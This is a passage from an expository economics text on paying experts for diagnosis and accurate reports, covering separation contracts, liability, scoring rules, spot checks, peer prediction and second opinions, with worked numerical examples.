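Since a flat fee would not make an independent diagnostician do the work, Bester and Dahm give her a fee that depends on what the customer later reports. They use the second expert, who provides the treatment, to keep his report honest. With δ = 0.5 and the constants chosen so that the customer pays 70, the payments in the example are:

| | Expensive treatment at once | Cheap treatment works | Cheap treatment fails |
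|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostician receives | 10 | 50 | −30 |
| Treating expert receives | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Customer pays | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The customer pays 70 whatever he reports, so he gains nothing by lying. The diagnostician earns 10 from either guess and 30 − *c* from doing her job, just as under the verified-outcome contract, and so she will diagnose at any cost up to 20. The treating expert follows her instructions. When the cheap treatment fails, the treating expert receives 100 for work that costs her 50 in today's money, and she takes the place of the third party in Macleod's analysis. Bester and Dahm prove that such payments achieve the first-best however costly delay is. (Some AI training methods use a related idea and reward a model's report about its work separately from the work itself.)

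The contract requires everyone to see which treatment the diagnostician prescribed and which one the customer received, but nobody has to verify whether it worked. It also requires that the three parties make no private deals. Bester and Dahm rule out side payments between the two experts, who would otherwise behave like a single expert. But the treating expert could also pay the customer a little to report failure, since he is exactly indifferent between reporting success and failure, and a report of failure brings her a profit of 50. The model assumes that she cannot botch a cheap treatment that should have worked, but a real mechanic could, and the contract would reward her for it.

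An earlier draft by Bester and Dahm cites American evidence in favour of separation. According to a federal report, doctors referred 37% of their prostate cancer patients for a costly radiation therapy before they acquired a financial interest in it and 56% afterwards, although there were cheaper and equally appropriate alternatives. These doctors chose to acquire the interest, so they may have changed in other ways too, but the increase is so large that it is hard to attribute to anything else. It shows that a stake in the treatment distorts advice, which was Darby and Karni's original argument for separation, but it leaves open whether independent doctors examine their patients more carefully.

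Separating diagnosis from treatment is also impractical when the expert has to do much of the treatment to make the diagnosis, as in some kinds of surgery. In other cases separation is practical but costs more, because the customer has to see two people. Bester and Dahm's results imply that a separate diagnosis is then more worth paying for when the delay after a failed first attempt is longer or more painful.

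### Legal liability

The law can penalise a wrong answer even where the contract does not. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets*, work out how large the damages should be. In their model, a court recognises undertreatment and overtreatment, each with its own probability, and awards a set amount for each. The expert gets only one attempt. Some experts know the right answer as soon as they see the customer, while others have to make a diagnosis that takes effort and that nobody observes.

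Liability makes it easier to keep an expert honest. An informed expert recommends the right treatment as long as the difference between the markups on the two treatments is smaller than the damages she expects to pay for recommending the wrong one. The markups therefore only have to be close, whereas they would have to be equal if damages were zero.

Damages large enough to make the expert honest may still be too small to make her diagnose. In the worked example without a second attempt, suppose she charges 70 for either treatment. Her markup is 50 on the cheap one and 10 on the expensive one, so without liability she would undertreat everybody. Suppose also that each failed cheap treatment costs her 80 in expected damages, because the customer wins in court four times out of five and receives 100 when he does. Selling everybody the cheap treatment then earns her 50 − 40 = 10, the same as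 selling everybody the expensive one. Diagnosing earns her 30 − *c*, so she diagnoses whenever *c* is less than 20. With smaller damages she would skip some worthwhile diagnoses. Larger damages would not make her diagnose more often at this price, since she can always earn 10 by selling everybody the expensive treatment.

The right award also depends on how often customers win. If a court recognised only one failure in five, it would have to award 400 for a loss of 100. In their own numerical example, Chen and colleagues arrive at damages of 500 for overtreatment that harms the customer by 30, since a court would recognise it one time in five. They note that awards above the actual loss are rare in practice. As the chance of verification approaches zero, which is the pure case of a credence good, liability cannot produce efficient diagnosis.

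Courts can sometimes recognise even overtreatment, which customers cannot detect themselves. Chen and colleagues mention an American hospital, John Dempsey, that gave patients a double chest scan at nearly ten times the national average rate, although experts saw little benefit in it for most of them. Such a comparison can reveal a pattern of unnecessary treatment, but it doesn't show which patients needed the scan.

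Even well-chosen damages may fail if prices are too low. When most experts can tell the answer at a glance, customers gain more from low prices than from the occasional careful diagnosis, so competition keeps prices low. In Chen and colleagues' example, a diagnosis is worth making if it costs no more than 25. If experts know the answer on sight 80% of the time, the best available damages induce the others to diagnose only if it costs no more than about 6.4. Experts who fear damages may also turn away customers whose problems are hard to diagnose.

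Chen and colleagues find that either a minimum price or a duty to treat every customer the expert has seen restores the first-best outcome. Hospitals already have such a duty in some emergencies, but it would be hard to impose on dentists, who can always refer a patient to a specialist. Liability insurance makes experts more willing to accept difficult cases, but an insured expert no longer bears the full cost of a wrong guess.

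### Paying for the diagnosis itself

All these contracts penalise bad results because the customer cannot see the expert's work. If he can see it, he can pay for it directly. A fee covers the cost of the diagnosis, the expert can collect it only by doing the diagnosis, and equal markups keep her honest about what she finds. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market in *Experts vs. discounters* is efficient under this condition. But it is demanding to require that the customer recognise a real diagnosis, since he may see a mechanic spend twenty minutes under the bonnet without knowing whether she was trying to find the fault.

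Even with visible effort, equal markups have a drawback for customers who dislike risk, as Bonroy, Lemarié and Tropéano show in *Credence Goods, Experts and Risk Aversion* (2013). At prices of 30 and 70, the customer does not know before the diagnosis which he will pay. Some customers would pay extra for certainty, which the expert can offer by selling everybody the expensive treatment at one price, without a diagnosis. In the worked example, a diagnosis is worth up to 20 to a customer who doesn't mind risk. If a risk-averse customer would pay 6 to avoid the uncertainty, the expert will diagnose him only when the diagnosis costs less than 14, and otherwise she will overtreat him.

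An expert who charges one price for both treatments after a diagnosis would earn more from the cheap one, so she would sell it to everybody. Bonroy and colleagues show that a liability clause ruling out undertreatment prevents this. The expert can no longer sell the cheap treatment to a customer with a major problem, and she has no reason to sell the expensive one to a customer with a minor problem, because it costs her more and brings in the same price. The customer gets the right treatment at a price he knew from the start.

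## Theory: paying for accuracy with scoring rules, spot checks and agreement

Sometimes the customer wants only an opinion and will find out later whether it was right. Suppose a mechanic inspects a used car for a buyer and states the probability that the gearbox will fail within a year. After the year, the buyer can pay her based on the probability she stated and whether the gearbox failed. A rule that sets such a payment is called a scoring rule. Meteorologists use scoring rules to judge weather forecasts, and some training methods for language models use them too.

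The rule has to make the inspection worth the effort and make honesty her best choice once she has inspected the car. Much of the classic theory deals only with honesty. A rule is proper if stating her true belief earns her, on average, at least as much as stating anything else. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as strictly proper if every other statement earns her less on average. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* adds that strictly proper rules reward expertise as well as honesty, so an evaluator can also use them to pay for effort. But *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) stresses that a proper rule can still pay too little for the work. Some proper rules pay far more for it than others.

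### Why a bent curve buys effort and a straight line does not

Let *q* be the mechanic's true belief that the gearbox will fail and *r* the probability she states. The outcome *x* is 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Let *G*(*q*) be the pay she expects when she believes *q* and says so. McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 worked out what every proper rule looks like. *G* must be convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and the payments must be

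*S*(*r*, *x*) = *G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*)(*x* − *r*)

This is the straight line that touches the graph of *G* at *r*. Stating *r* amounts to choosing that line as a bet, which pays her the height of its right end if the gearbox fails and of its left end if it survives. If she believes the probability of failure is *q*, her expected payment is the line's height at *q*. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so no statement can give her an expected payment above *G*(*q*), and truthfully stating *q* gives her exactly that.

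The same curve determines what an inspection is worth to her. If she skips it, she still holds the prior belief *h* and expects *G*(*h*). If she inspects, her belief moves up or down to some new value *Q*, and these values average out to *h*. The inspection therefore raises her expected pay by

E[*G*(*Q*)] − *G*(*h*)

where E stands for the average over what she might find. On a convex curve this gain is never negative, and it is larger the more the curve bends between the beliefs she might end up with.

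Under flat pay, *G* is a horizontal line. Every statement gives the inspector the same bet, so she earns the same whether she lies or tells the truth, and flat pay is proper but not strictly proper. She gains nothing by inspecting, because the average of points on a straight line lies on the line. A bonus for every gearbox that survives, whatever she said about it, would give the line a slope but keep it straight, so she would still gain nothing by inspecting.

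### A worked example

The most familiar strictly proper rule is the quadratic one, which pays

*a*[1 − (*x* − *r*)²]

where *a* is the most she can earn. Suppose half of all gearboxes of this type fail within the year, and an inspection costs her 5. If she skips it, her best statement is 0.5, which earns 0.75*a* whatever happens. If an inspection always reveals the truth, she can state 0 or 1 and earn *a*. The inspection raises her pay by 0.25*a*, so *a* must be at least 20.

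Now suppose the inspection is right only 80% of the time. Her belief is then 0.8 or 0.2. If she reports it, she earns 0.96*a* when the inspection was right and 0.36*a* when it was wrong, or 0.84*a* on average. The gain from inspecting shrinks to 0.09*a*, so *a* must be about 56 to get her to inspect, nearly three times as much as before.

Under the quadratic rule, inspecting always raises her expected pay by *a* times the variance of the belief she will hold afterwards. This makes routine cases expensive. If only one gearbox in ten fails, even a perfect inspection raises her expected pay by just 0.09*a*, so *a* must again be about 56. If one in a hundred fails, *a* must be about 505. Equal markups also required the strongest conscience in routine cases.

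### The best rule when payments have a cap

Doubling every payment doubles the incentive, so there is a best rule only if something limits the payments. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) require every payment to lie between zero and a cap, and look for the proper rule that makes the inspection worth most to the expert. They prove that the graph of *G* should be a V with its corner at the prior belief. Roughly, the cap limits how much the slope can change in total, and a V puts the whole change at the belief she starts from.

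When failure and survival are equally likely before she inspects, this rule has her say which is more likely and pays her the full cap if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. With a cap of 10, guessing earns her 5 on average and knowing earns her 10, so the extra 5 just covers the cost of the inspection. The quadratic rule needed a top payment of 20 to do the same. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) shows that if an inspection costs *c* and reveals the truth with probability *p*, and otherwise reveals nothing, the smallest cap that works is 2*c*/*p*.

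For other priors the two prizes have to differ. If one gearbox in ten fails, a correct warning should earn nine times as much as a correct all-clear. Always warning and never warning then earn the same on average, so she gains nothing by favouring one answer without looking. Equal prizes would still work for a perfect inspection, but not for one that is right 80% of the time. Even after a bad result the chance of failure is only 31%, so she would say "it will last" whatever she found and have no reason to look.

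Working through both rules for an effort cost of 5 gives these top payments:

| Share of gearboxes that fail | Accuracy of the inspection | Top payment, quadratic rule | Top payment, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 20 | 10 |
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 56 | 17 |
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 56 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 330 | 83 |

The quadratic rule does worst where the inspection moves her belief only a little, because its curve bends gently everywhere. In its favour, the evaluator can use it without knowing how often gearboxes fail. Li and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no other rule that ignores the prior beats it by more than a factor of 32. (That is a loose guarantee, but some guarantee is better than none.)

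The evaluator also learns less under the V-shaped rule. A mechanic who is 60% sure of a failure and one who is 90% sure get the same payment for the same statement, and neither gains by saying how sure she is. Li and colleagues suggest mixing in a very small amount of a strictly proper rule, which restores a slight reason to report exact confidence while barely weakening the incentive for effort.

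This work grew out of classrooms where students mark each other's work. Suppose a marking scheme has ten elements, and a careful reading has only a one in ten chance of settling each one. If the teacher scores the elements separately and averages them, reading carefully improves about a tenth of the student's score. If the student can instead choose, after reading, which element the teacher will score, she will have at least one settled element to pick about 65% of the time. The reward for reading then no longer shrinks as the scheme gets longer.

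So far the expert either does the work or doesn't. Often she can choose how much work to do. The V is then a poor choice, because once she is fairly sure which side of the prior her estimate will fall on, further checking earns her almost nothing. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) study an expert who must state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and who can flip it today as often as she likes at a fixed cost per flip. For each proper rule, they derive a single number that predicts her average error when the cost per flip is small, and they find the one rule that minimises it.

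In their result, the number of flips she chooses grows with the square root of the payment, and her error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips. Halving her error therefore takes four times as many flips, and the evaluator has to pay sixteen times as much to get them.

Other assumptions about the work lead to other scoring rules. Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, assumes that a forecaster pays a constant amount for each unit of precision, and according to Li and colleagues the best rule under his constraints is quadratic. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (2025), on private-market investing, finds that when the evaluator counts the payments as a cost, the best contract may deliberately aim for less than the most precise information to save on commission.

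### Experts who dislike risk

Everything above assumes that the expert cares only about her average pay. Liu and Saona show that if she also dislikes risk, the quadratic rule can easily lead her to misreport. Suppose *a* = 100 and an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success. If she reports 75%, she earns 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. If she reports 50%, she earns 75 for certain. A sufficiently cautious analyst prefers the certain 75, so she tells the evaluator 50% instead of 75%.

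If the evaluator knows how cautious the expert is, he can adjust the payments to restore honesty, and the best rule for effort again has its corner at the prior. But the evaluator usually doesn't know. Liu and Saona prove that, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty, only two kinds of fixed payment keep experts honest however cautious they are. One is pay that ignores the forecast, which gives them no reason to work. The other is a fixed prize for naming the likelier outcome. Lotteries over fixed prizes can elicit exact probabilities, but they are more awkward to run.

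The prize for the likelier outcome rewards work, but how much depends on the expert's attitude to risk. If the prize is 1, the odds are even and the signal is right three times in four, the signal is worth 0.25 to an expert who doesn't mind risk, 0.263 to a moderately cautious one and almost nothing to an extremely cautious one.

### Checking only some of the answers

When finding out the truth is expensive, an evaluator can check a random share of the answers, pay for accuracy on those, and pay a flat amount or nothing for the rest. The flat amount, like an upfront fee, doesn't affect the respondent's choices.

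If the evaluator checks one answer in ten, the gain from a perfect inspection under the quadratic rule falls from 0.25*a* to 0.025*a*, and *a* has to rise from 20 to 200. For the inspection that is right 80% of the time, it rises from 56 to about 556. In general, if *g* is the gain from diligence on a checked answer when the top payment is 1, and π is the share of answers checked, then

*a* ≥ *c* / (π*g*)

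A payment of 200 on one answer in ten averages 20 per answer, so in theory the evaluator can skip nine tenths of the checks without paying the expert more. But large, rare payments are hard to promise credibly, and they put off experts who dislike risk. An evaluator who can pay at most 100 for a checked answer has to check at least one in five to keep the average at 20. The expert must also be unable to guess which answers will be checked, or she will work only on those.

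A check may also be wrong. In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, Xia (2025) considers a firm that asks a consultant whether a new product will be profitable in the long run. The firm has to pay the consultant years before anybody knows, so it bases the pay on early sales. In the example with even odds, suppose the expert can learn the truth for 5 and wins a prize if her answer matches an imperfect check. If the check is right 70% of the time, she wins 70% of the time by knowing the truth and 50% by guessing, so the prize must be 25, compared with 10 for a perfect check. If the check is right 51% of the time, the prize must be 500.

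Xia proves that an evaluator who can pay enough can get the expert to acquire any feasible information, even when the check is noisy, as long as repeating the check many times would distinguish the possible truths. But the cost can rise without limit as the check gets noisier.

In some trades the evaluator can demand proof up front. In *Brave New Data* (2026), the expert searches for a certificate, which is verifiable evidence for one answer or the other, and the best contract pays nothing without one. When searching takes little effort, the contract pays the same for either certificate, which works because a guess earns nothing. When searching takes more effort, the best contract rewards only one of the certificates, even if the two answers are otherwise alike.

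### Why overtreatment escapes the score

What a mechanic says about a gearbox doesn't affect whether it fails. But when her answer leads to a repair, the repair can destroy the evidence of whether it was needed, since a car with a new cooler runs either way. Payment based on the outcome then can't depend on whether she was right, so Xia's condition fails.

The evaluator can still score the other answer if somebody can verify whether a cheap repair worked. In the earlier market, with even odds, a single attempt and a diagnosis that costs 5, suppose the customer refunds the cost of whatever treatment the expert provides. He also pays her 10 for any expensive repair, 20 for a cheap repair that works and nothing for one that fails. Either guess earns her 10 on average. Diagnosing earns her 15 on average, minus 5 for her effort, which is also 10, so she is just willing to do it.

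This scheme is related to the contracts for verified results. It discourages overtreatment by making a successful cheap repair more profitable, but it never catches a mechanic who overtreats. It also needs a top payment of 20, twice the prize needed for right answers when the truth was always revealed. Someone has to inspect the car before the repair or test the old cooler afterwards to score the expensive recommendation itself.

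### Paying experts for agreeing with each other

When the truth never comes out, the evaluator can still compare several experts' reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed this in 2005 as "peer prediction", which pays an expert according to how well her report predicts a colleague's. If the colleague is honest and their findings are correlated, her best strategy is to be honest too.

Comparing a grader with a benchmark can reward honesty only if the benchmark is correlated with what the grader observed. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tests ways of doing economic theory with language models, describes an attempt to make graders honest that failed because it compared each grader with a statistic independent of anything that grader had observed. Grading honestly therefore could not earn more than giving the same grade every time.

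The problem the field has studied most is that experts can agree without working. Suppose two graders each mark essays as good or poor, and each earns 10 whenever their marks match. If both call every essay good, both earn 10 every time without reading anything. Neither has a reason to act differently, since a grader who reads carefully and calls an essay poor loses her 10. Economists call this an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing her behaviour alone.

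Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a neat way to take the profit out of it. In their model each grader chooses whether to put in effort, and a grader who doesn't is no better than a coin toss. In the simplest version of their scheme, the evaluator works out each payment as follows:

- Compare the two graders' marks on an essay that both of them graded, and count 1 if they match.
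- Take another essay that only the first grader marked and another that only the second marked, compare those two marks, and subtract 1 if they match.
- Multiply the result by a fixed amount β.

The subtraction removes the agreement expected from two people who mark without reading the essays. If both call everything good, their marks match on the unrelated essays as well as the shared one, so they earn zero. If both toss coins, they earn zero on average.

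If half of the essays are good and both graders always judge correctly, they agree on every shared essay and on half of the unrelated pairs, so each earns 0.5β per essay on average. If each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of shared essays and each earns 0.18β. In general, if a share *P* of essays are good and graders are right with probability *p*, the average payment per essay is 2β(2*p* − 1)²*P*(1 − *P*). (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the 2.) If reading an essay costs 5, β has to be at least 10 for perfect graders and about 28 for those who are right 80% of the time.

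Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest work by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays the graders more. Calling everything good is still an equilibrium, because a grader whose colleagues all do it earns zero whether she reads or not, but graders no longer have a reason to prefer it. They also show that honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that one of the colleagues is a trusted and competent grader.

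### When checks do better than agreement

The proof assumes that graders who don't read have nothing to coordinate on. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that they nearly always do, such as an essay's length, which anyone can see at a glance. Suppose half of the essays are long, length is unrelated to quality, and all the graders call long essays good and short ones poor. They agree on every shared essay and on half of the unrelated pairs, so without reading they earn 0.5β per essay, the same as perfect graders, which is 15 when β = 30. Honest graders who are right 80% of the time earn 5.4, or 0.4 after subtracting the effort of reading.

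No cleverer formula solves this in general. Gao and colleagues consider every scheme that computes pay from the graders' reports alone, without relying on advance knowledge of how honest reports are distributed. If some feature of the essays that takes no effort to observe has exactly the same statistical pattern as careful marks, any such scheme pays the same for both. Careful marks also require the work of reading, so every grader is better off if they all report that feature instead.

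Someone who reads the essay can tell the two apart. Gao and colleagues compare two schemes in which a teaching assistant checks a random share of the essays. In both, graders earn more for agreeing with the assistant on a checked essay. On unchecked essays, one scheme pays for agreement with other graders and the other pays a flat amount. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, paying for agreement never reduces the number of checks needed, even though it uses more information. The proof covers all the general-purpose agreement schemes they could find.

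In the essay example, suppose the assistant is always right and graders earn the same kind of payment for agreeing with her, β times the excess over chance. An honest grader who is right 80% of the time earns 0.3β on a checked essay, and one who grades by length earns nothing. With flat pay on the rest, reading is worthwhile if the share of essays checked times 0.3β is at least 5. The minimum share is 56% for β = 30 and 5.6% for β = 300.

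If the graders are paid for agreement on the unchecked essays, the checks also have to outweigh what they earn by all grading by length. At β = 30, the evaluator has to check 78% of the essays before honest work pays the graders as much as this shortcut. Raising β to 300 lowers the share only to 54%, and no β can bring it below about 52%, because larger stakes also make the shortcut more profitable. The evaluator could raise the stakes on the checked essays alone, but as those stakes rise, the agreement pay matters less and the scheme gradually turns into flat pay with checks.

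Another advantage of flat pay is that, with enough checks, a grader does best by reading and reporting honestly no matter what the other graders do. Under agreement pay, her best choice depends on what she thinks they will do. Gao and her coauthors had already used flat pay with checks to grade a large class over three years, and they report that it worked well.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks in a footnote as very wasteful at the scale needed. The disagreement is mostly about stakes. Gao and colleagues assume that the evaluator gives rewards in marks or points, which it can hand out freely, so only the checks are scarce. On a crowdsourcing site that pays a few cents per task, β may be small, and at β = 10 a grader who is right 80% of the time would not find reading worthwhile even if every essay were checked.

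Shortcuts that are partly right are harder to deter. If length predicts quality correctly 75% of the time, a grader who reads and is right 80% of the time earns only 0.05β more per checked essay than one who judges by length. At β = 300, the share of essays that the assistant has to check rises from 5.6% to a third. If length predicted quality perfectly, no amount of checking would make graders read, but the evaluator would not need them to.

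## Theory: second opinions, rival sellers and opposed advocates

A customer can get a crude version of pay for agreement without designing a scheme, by taking his car to two mechanics separately and buying the repair only if they give the same answer. A mechanic who guesses then risks losing the sale. In *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (2003), Pesendorfer and Wolinsky studied how well this works when experts also compete on price.

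In their model an expert earns the same from every treatment, so she has no reason to misreport what she finds. Diagnosis takes effort *c*, which nobody else sees. There are very many possible problems, and only the matching treatment helps. Schneider (2017), in *Determinants of Human Cooperation*, restates the model in equations simple enough to work through by hand. An expert finds the right treatment if she does the work and names a wrong one if she doesn't. Each visit takes the customer *s* in time and trouble, and he pays *p* to the expert he buys from. He can buy on the first recommendation, or keep visiting experts until two agree and buy from one of those two.

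### How a matching opinion rewards work

With so many possible problems, two guesses almost never match. Liu and Ma (2022) point out in *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods* that if two experts agree, both must have done the work.

Let *m* be the share of an expert's visitors who will buy only after two opinions match. If she works, she sells to half of these visitors, since each of them picks one of the two experts who agreed. If she guesses, she sells to none of them. Her other visitors buy whatever she recommends. Working therefore pays if

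*mp*/2 ≥ *c*

With *c* = 5 and a price of 50, the work is worthwhile if at least one visitor in five is looking for a match. At a price of 10, every visitor has to be looking for one. Below 10, no amount of checking makes the work worthwhile.

The expert must not know what her colleague said, because a customer who mentions the first opinion gives her an answer to copy. The result also depends on the long list of possible problems. If there were only two treatments, each equally likely to be right, a guess would be right half the time, and the lowest price that rewards work would at least double, to 20. Schneider finds the same difficulty with skilled experts who can sometimes name the right treatment at a glance. They need a higher price, or more customers who check, before they will put effort into a case.

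### Why some experts still guess

If every expert always worked, no customer would pay for a second visit. But if nobody checked, no expert would work. In equilibrium, experts guess just often enough that customers are indifferent between trusting one opinion and looking for a match. If *V* is the value of the right treatment and *z* is the chance that an expert gives the right answer, that means

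*zV* − *s* = *V* − 2*s*/*z*

The left side is what a customer gains, not counting the price of the treatment, if he buys on one opinion. The right side is what he gains by searching for a match, which takes 2/*z* visits on average. With *V* = 100 and *s* = 10, the equation holds when *z* is 0.87 or 0.23. So customers are indifferent between buying on one opinion and searching when advice is good, and also when it is so poor that finding a match takes nearly nine visits on average.

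Suppose an authority fixes the price at 50. Experts can then be right 87% of the time, and most customers buy on the first opinion. The total surplus is about 72 per customer, compared with 85 in the first-best, where every customer would make one visit and get one careful diagnosis. The difference comes from wrong guesses and extra visits, and no price removes both.

### What price competition does

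Suppose experts set their own prices. They all charge 10 and are right 87% of the time, until one of them cuts her price to 9. Customers whose two opinions match will now always buy from her, so she earns 9 on a confirmed diagnosis instead of an average of 5. She still has a reason to work, and customers are glad to visit her. But if her rivals also cut their prices to 9, they all share those customers again. Each expert then earns an average of 4.5 from a diagnosis that costs 5 to make, so they all stop working.

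The outcome with good advice therefore does not survive when experts can set their own prices. The outcome with bad advice does, because a price cut there puts customers off. A customer who pays less loses less by buying on a wrong guess, so he is more willing to buy without checking, and the expert who cut her price has less reason to work. He accepts slightly worse advice for a lower price when advice is good, but not when it is right only 23% of the time and each wasted visit costs him 10.

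| | Price fixed at 50 | Price fixed at 10 | Free prices (between 10 and 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an expert is right | 87% | 87% | 23% |
| Average visits per customer | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3 to 9 |
| Total surplus | 72 | 67 | 3 to 9 |

Pesendorfer and Wolinsky describe this tension between price competition and effort, and it is why they find that limiting price competition raises welfare. How the gain is shared depends on the price. At a price of 50, most of it goes to the experts, while at 10 they only cover their costs and customers get all 67.

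A fixed price makes the better outcome possible but does not guarantee it, because at either price there is also an equilibrium where no expert works and no customer comes. At a price of 10, the outcome with 23% accuracy is possible too, whereas at 50 customers would stay away if advice were that poor. Schneider also finds that unregulated prices can do as well as fixed ones where enough experts are highly skilled and visits cost little, so the case for price control is strongest in trades where few experts are highly skilled.

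The market with free prices still fails when visits are cheaper. If a visit cost 5 instead of 10, the remaining solution for *z* would drop to 0.11. A customer would then gain less than 6 before paying for the treatment, but experts won't work for a price below 10.

### Second opinions when diagnoses can be wrong

Honest mistakes weaken the reward for work. If a careful diagnosis is right 80% of the time, two diligent experts sometimes disagree, and the lowest workable price in the example rises from 10 to 12.5.

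Honest mistakes also make it harder to tell when an expert is lying. Baumann and Rasch (2023), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, study a market where experts may misdiagnose or cheat and customers can seek a second opinion. If experts sometimes fail to recognise a minor problem, better diagnosis may not help customers, because experts can offset the benefit by fraudulently recommending the major treatment more often. Customers still seek second opinions as often as before.

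This is probably because customers respond to the total share of unnecessary major treatments, whatever causes them. Suppose a second opinion becomes worthwhile once that share passes 20 percent. If honest errors account for 15 percentage points, experts can add 5 points of fraud before customers start to check. If better tests cut the errors to 5 points, experts can add 15 points of fraud. Baumann and Rasch find no such simple pattern when experts can also miss major problems.

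Diagnostic errors also make second opinions less useful. In *Doing Less for More* (2025), a customer on his second visit may turn down a minor treatment because even an honest expert could have missed a major problem. He always accepts the major treatment, which is sure to work. So the customer who most needs protection from overtreatment may not believe the expert who recommends the minor treatment.

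Advisers may also respond to second opinions in ways these models leave out. *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein) reports four experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. The bias grew when they knew the second opinion was poor and shrank when they knew it was good.

### Sellers who let others do the diagnosis

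In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model, the customer buys treatment from an expert who has diagnosed him. In practice, he can often take the diagnosis to a cheaper seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer study this in *Experts vs. discounters*, where discounters sell any treatment at cost but cannot diagnose. Treatment failure is verifiable in their model, so without discounters a warranty would be enough to make experts work. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky rule out such warranties by assuming that nobody can verify success.

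In the worked example, the prices that keep the expert diagnosing are again 60 for the expensive treatment, which is its cost, and 30 for the cheap one, which costs her 20. The customer pays nothing for the diagnosis. The markup of 10 on the cheap treatment is *c*/(1 − *h*), the smallest that stops her from selling everybody the expensive one. To stop her from selling everybody the cheap one, her warranty must pay the customer at least *c*/[*h*(1 − *h*)], here 20, if the cheap treatment fails.

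But a customer who has just learned that his problem is minor can buy the same treatment from a discounter for 20. If the extra trip costs him less than 10, he leaves. The expert keeps only the customers on whom she earns nothing, and cannot cover the cost of diagnosing. Honest diagnosis survives only if

*s* ≥ *c*/(1 − *h*)

If the trip costs less and experts must either always diagnose or never diagnose, they stop giving advice. Customers then order the expensive treatment from a discounter without a diagnosis, which wastes 15 per customer in the example.

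Experts can also keep customers by making their advice less reliable. Suppose the trip costs 6 and a failed cheap treatment costs the customer 100 in lost use. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's equilibrium, the expert diagnoses three in four customers and recommends the cheap treatment to the rest without a diagnosis. A customer who is told "cheap" therefore has a 20% chance of needing the expensive treatment. Because he can't fully trust the advice, the expert's warranty is worth 4 to him. Together with the 6 he saves on the trip, this just offsets her higher price, so he stays.

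This is only slightly better than having no advice. The undiagnosed customers lose so much when the cheap treatment fails that the average loss is 13.75, compared with 15 if everybody buys the expensive treatment without a diagnosis. If the trip cost less than about 5.7, the expert would have to guess so often that customers would do better at the discounter.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer propose a diagnosis fee that the customer pays only if the expert recommends the cheap treatment and he refuses to buy it from her. With a trip cost of 6, a fee of 4 is enough to remove his gain from leaving. He never pays it, and experts diagnose everybody. Many car and computer repairers charge similar fees, which they waive if the customer has the repair done in the same shop.

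Another solution would be to charge 10 for the diagnosis, sell the cheap treatment at its cost of 20 and sell the expensive one at a loss, for 50. The discounter could not undercut any of these prices. But resellers would buy up the expensive good, and an expert who had agreed to sell it at a loss could always falsely claim that it was out of stock. More than twenty American states also restrict sales below cost.

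A manufacturer who controls both kinds of shop could protect the experts by refusing to supply discounters, much as a fixed price protects them in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's market. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that such a monopolist's restrictions cause other waste. The monopolist may send customers to an expert when trying the cheap product first would be better, or withhold the expensive product from customers after the cheap one has failed them.

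### Experts who refer customers to each other

Experts can also divide the work between them. In *Information acquisition, referral, and organization*, Grassi and Ma (2016) consider two experts who receive the same fixed fee per client. One handles easy cases at lower cost, and the other handles complicated cases at lower cost. Either can put effort into finding out how hard a case is and then refer the client to the other for a price.

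Only the specialist in easy cases makes the effort to examine her clients. She keeps the cases that look easy and refers the rest to her colleague, who can handle them at lower cost. He would also like to pass on his costliest clients, but she does not want complicated cases, so he has no one to refer them to and does not examine his clients.

Merging the two practices can fix the referrals. If the expert who refers a client must bear the cost of treating him, she sends each client to whoever is likely to treat him more cheaply. But the colleague who receives the client then has no reason to keep costs down, because the referring expert pays them. Equal markups similarly remove the expert's reason to put effort into the diagnosis.

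### Paying each side to win

Equal pay is meant to keep experts neutral. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues for giving them opposite interests instead, as courts do with opposing lawyers.

For example, a town might have to decide whether to widen a road, close it to cars or leave it alone. Searching for evidence for widening costs 5 and succeeds 40% of the time. The same is true of searching for evidence for closing, and the two searches are independent. If the evidence points only one way, the town should follow it. If there is evidence on both sides or on neither, it should leave the road alone. Nobody can see who has searched, and the town can make pay depend only on its final decision.

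On a flat fee, a single investigator has no reason to search. Suppose the town instead pays her a prize whenever it changes the road. She wins the prize 40% of the time if she searches one side and 48% if she searches both, because evidence for closing may cancel the evidence for widening that she already has. The second search costs her 5 and raises her chance of winning by 8 percentage points, so the prize must be at least 62.5 to make that search worth her while. At that prize, she earns 30 on average for work that costs her 10. If each search found evidence half the time or more, no prize would persuade her to do both.

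The problem is worse if she can look at one side before deciding whether to look at the other. To keep her searching after she has found evidence, the town would have to pay more for leaving the road alone than for changing it, but it can't do that and also pay less for leaving it alone, as it would have to do to keep her searching after she has found nothing.

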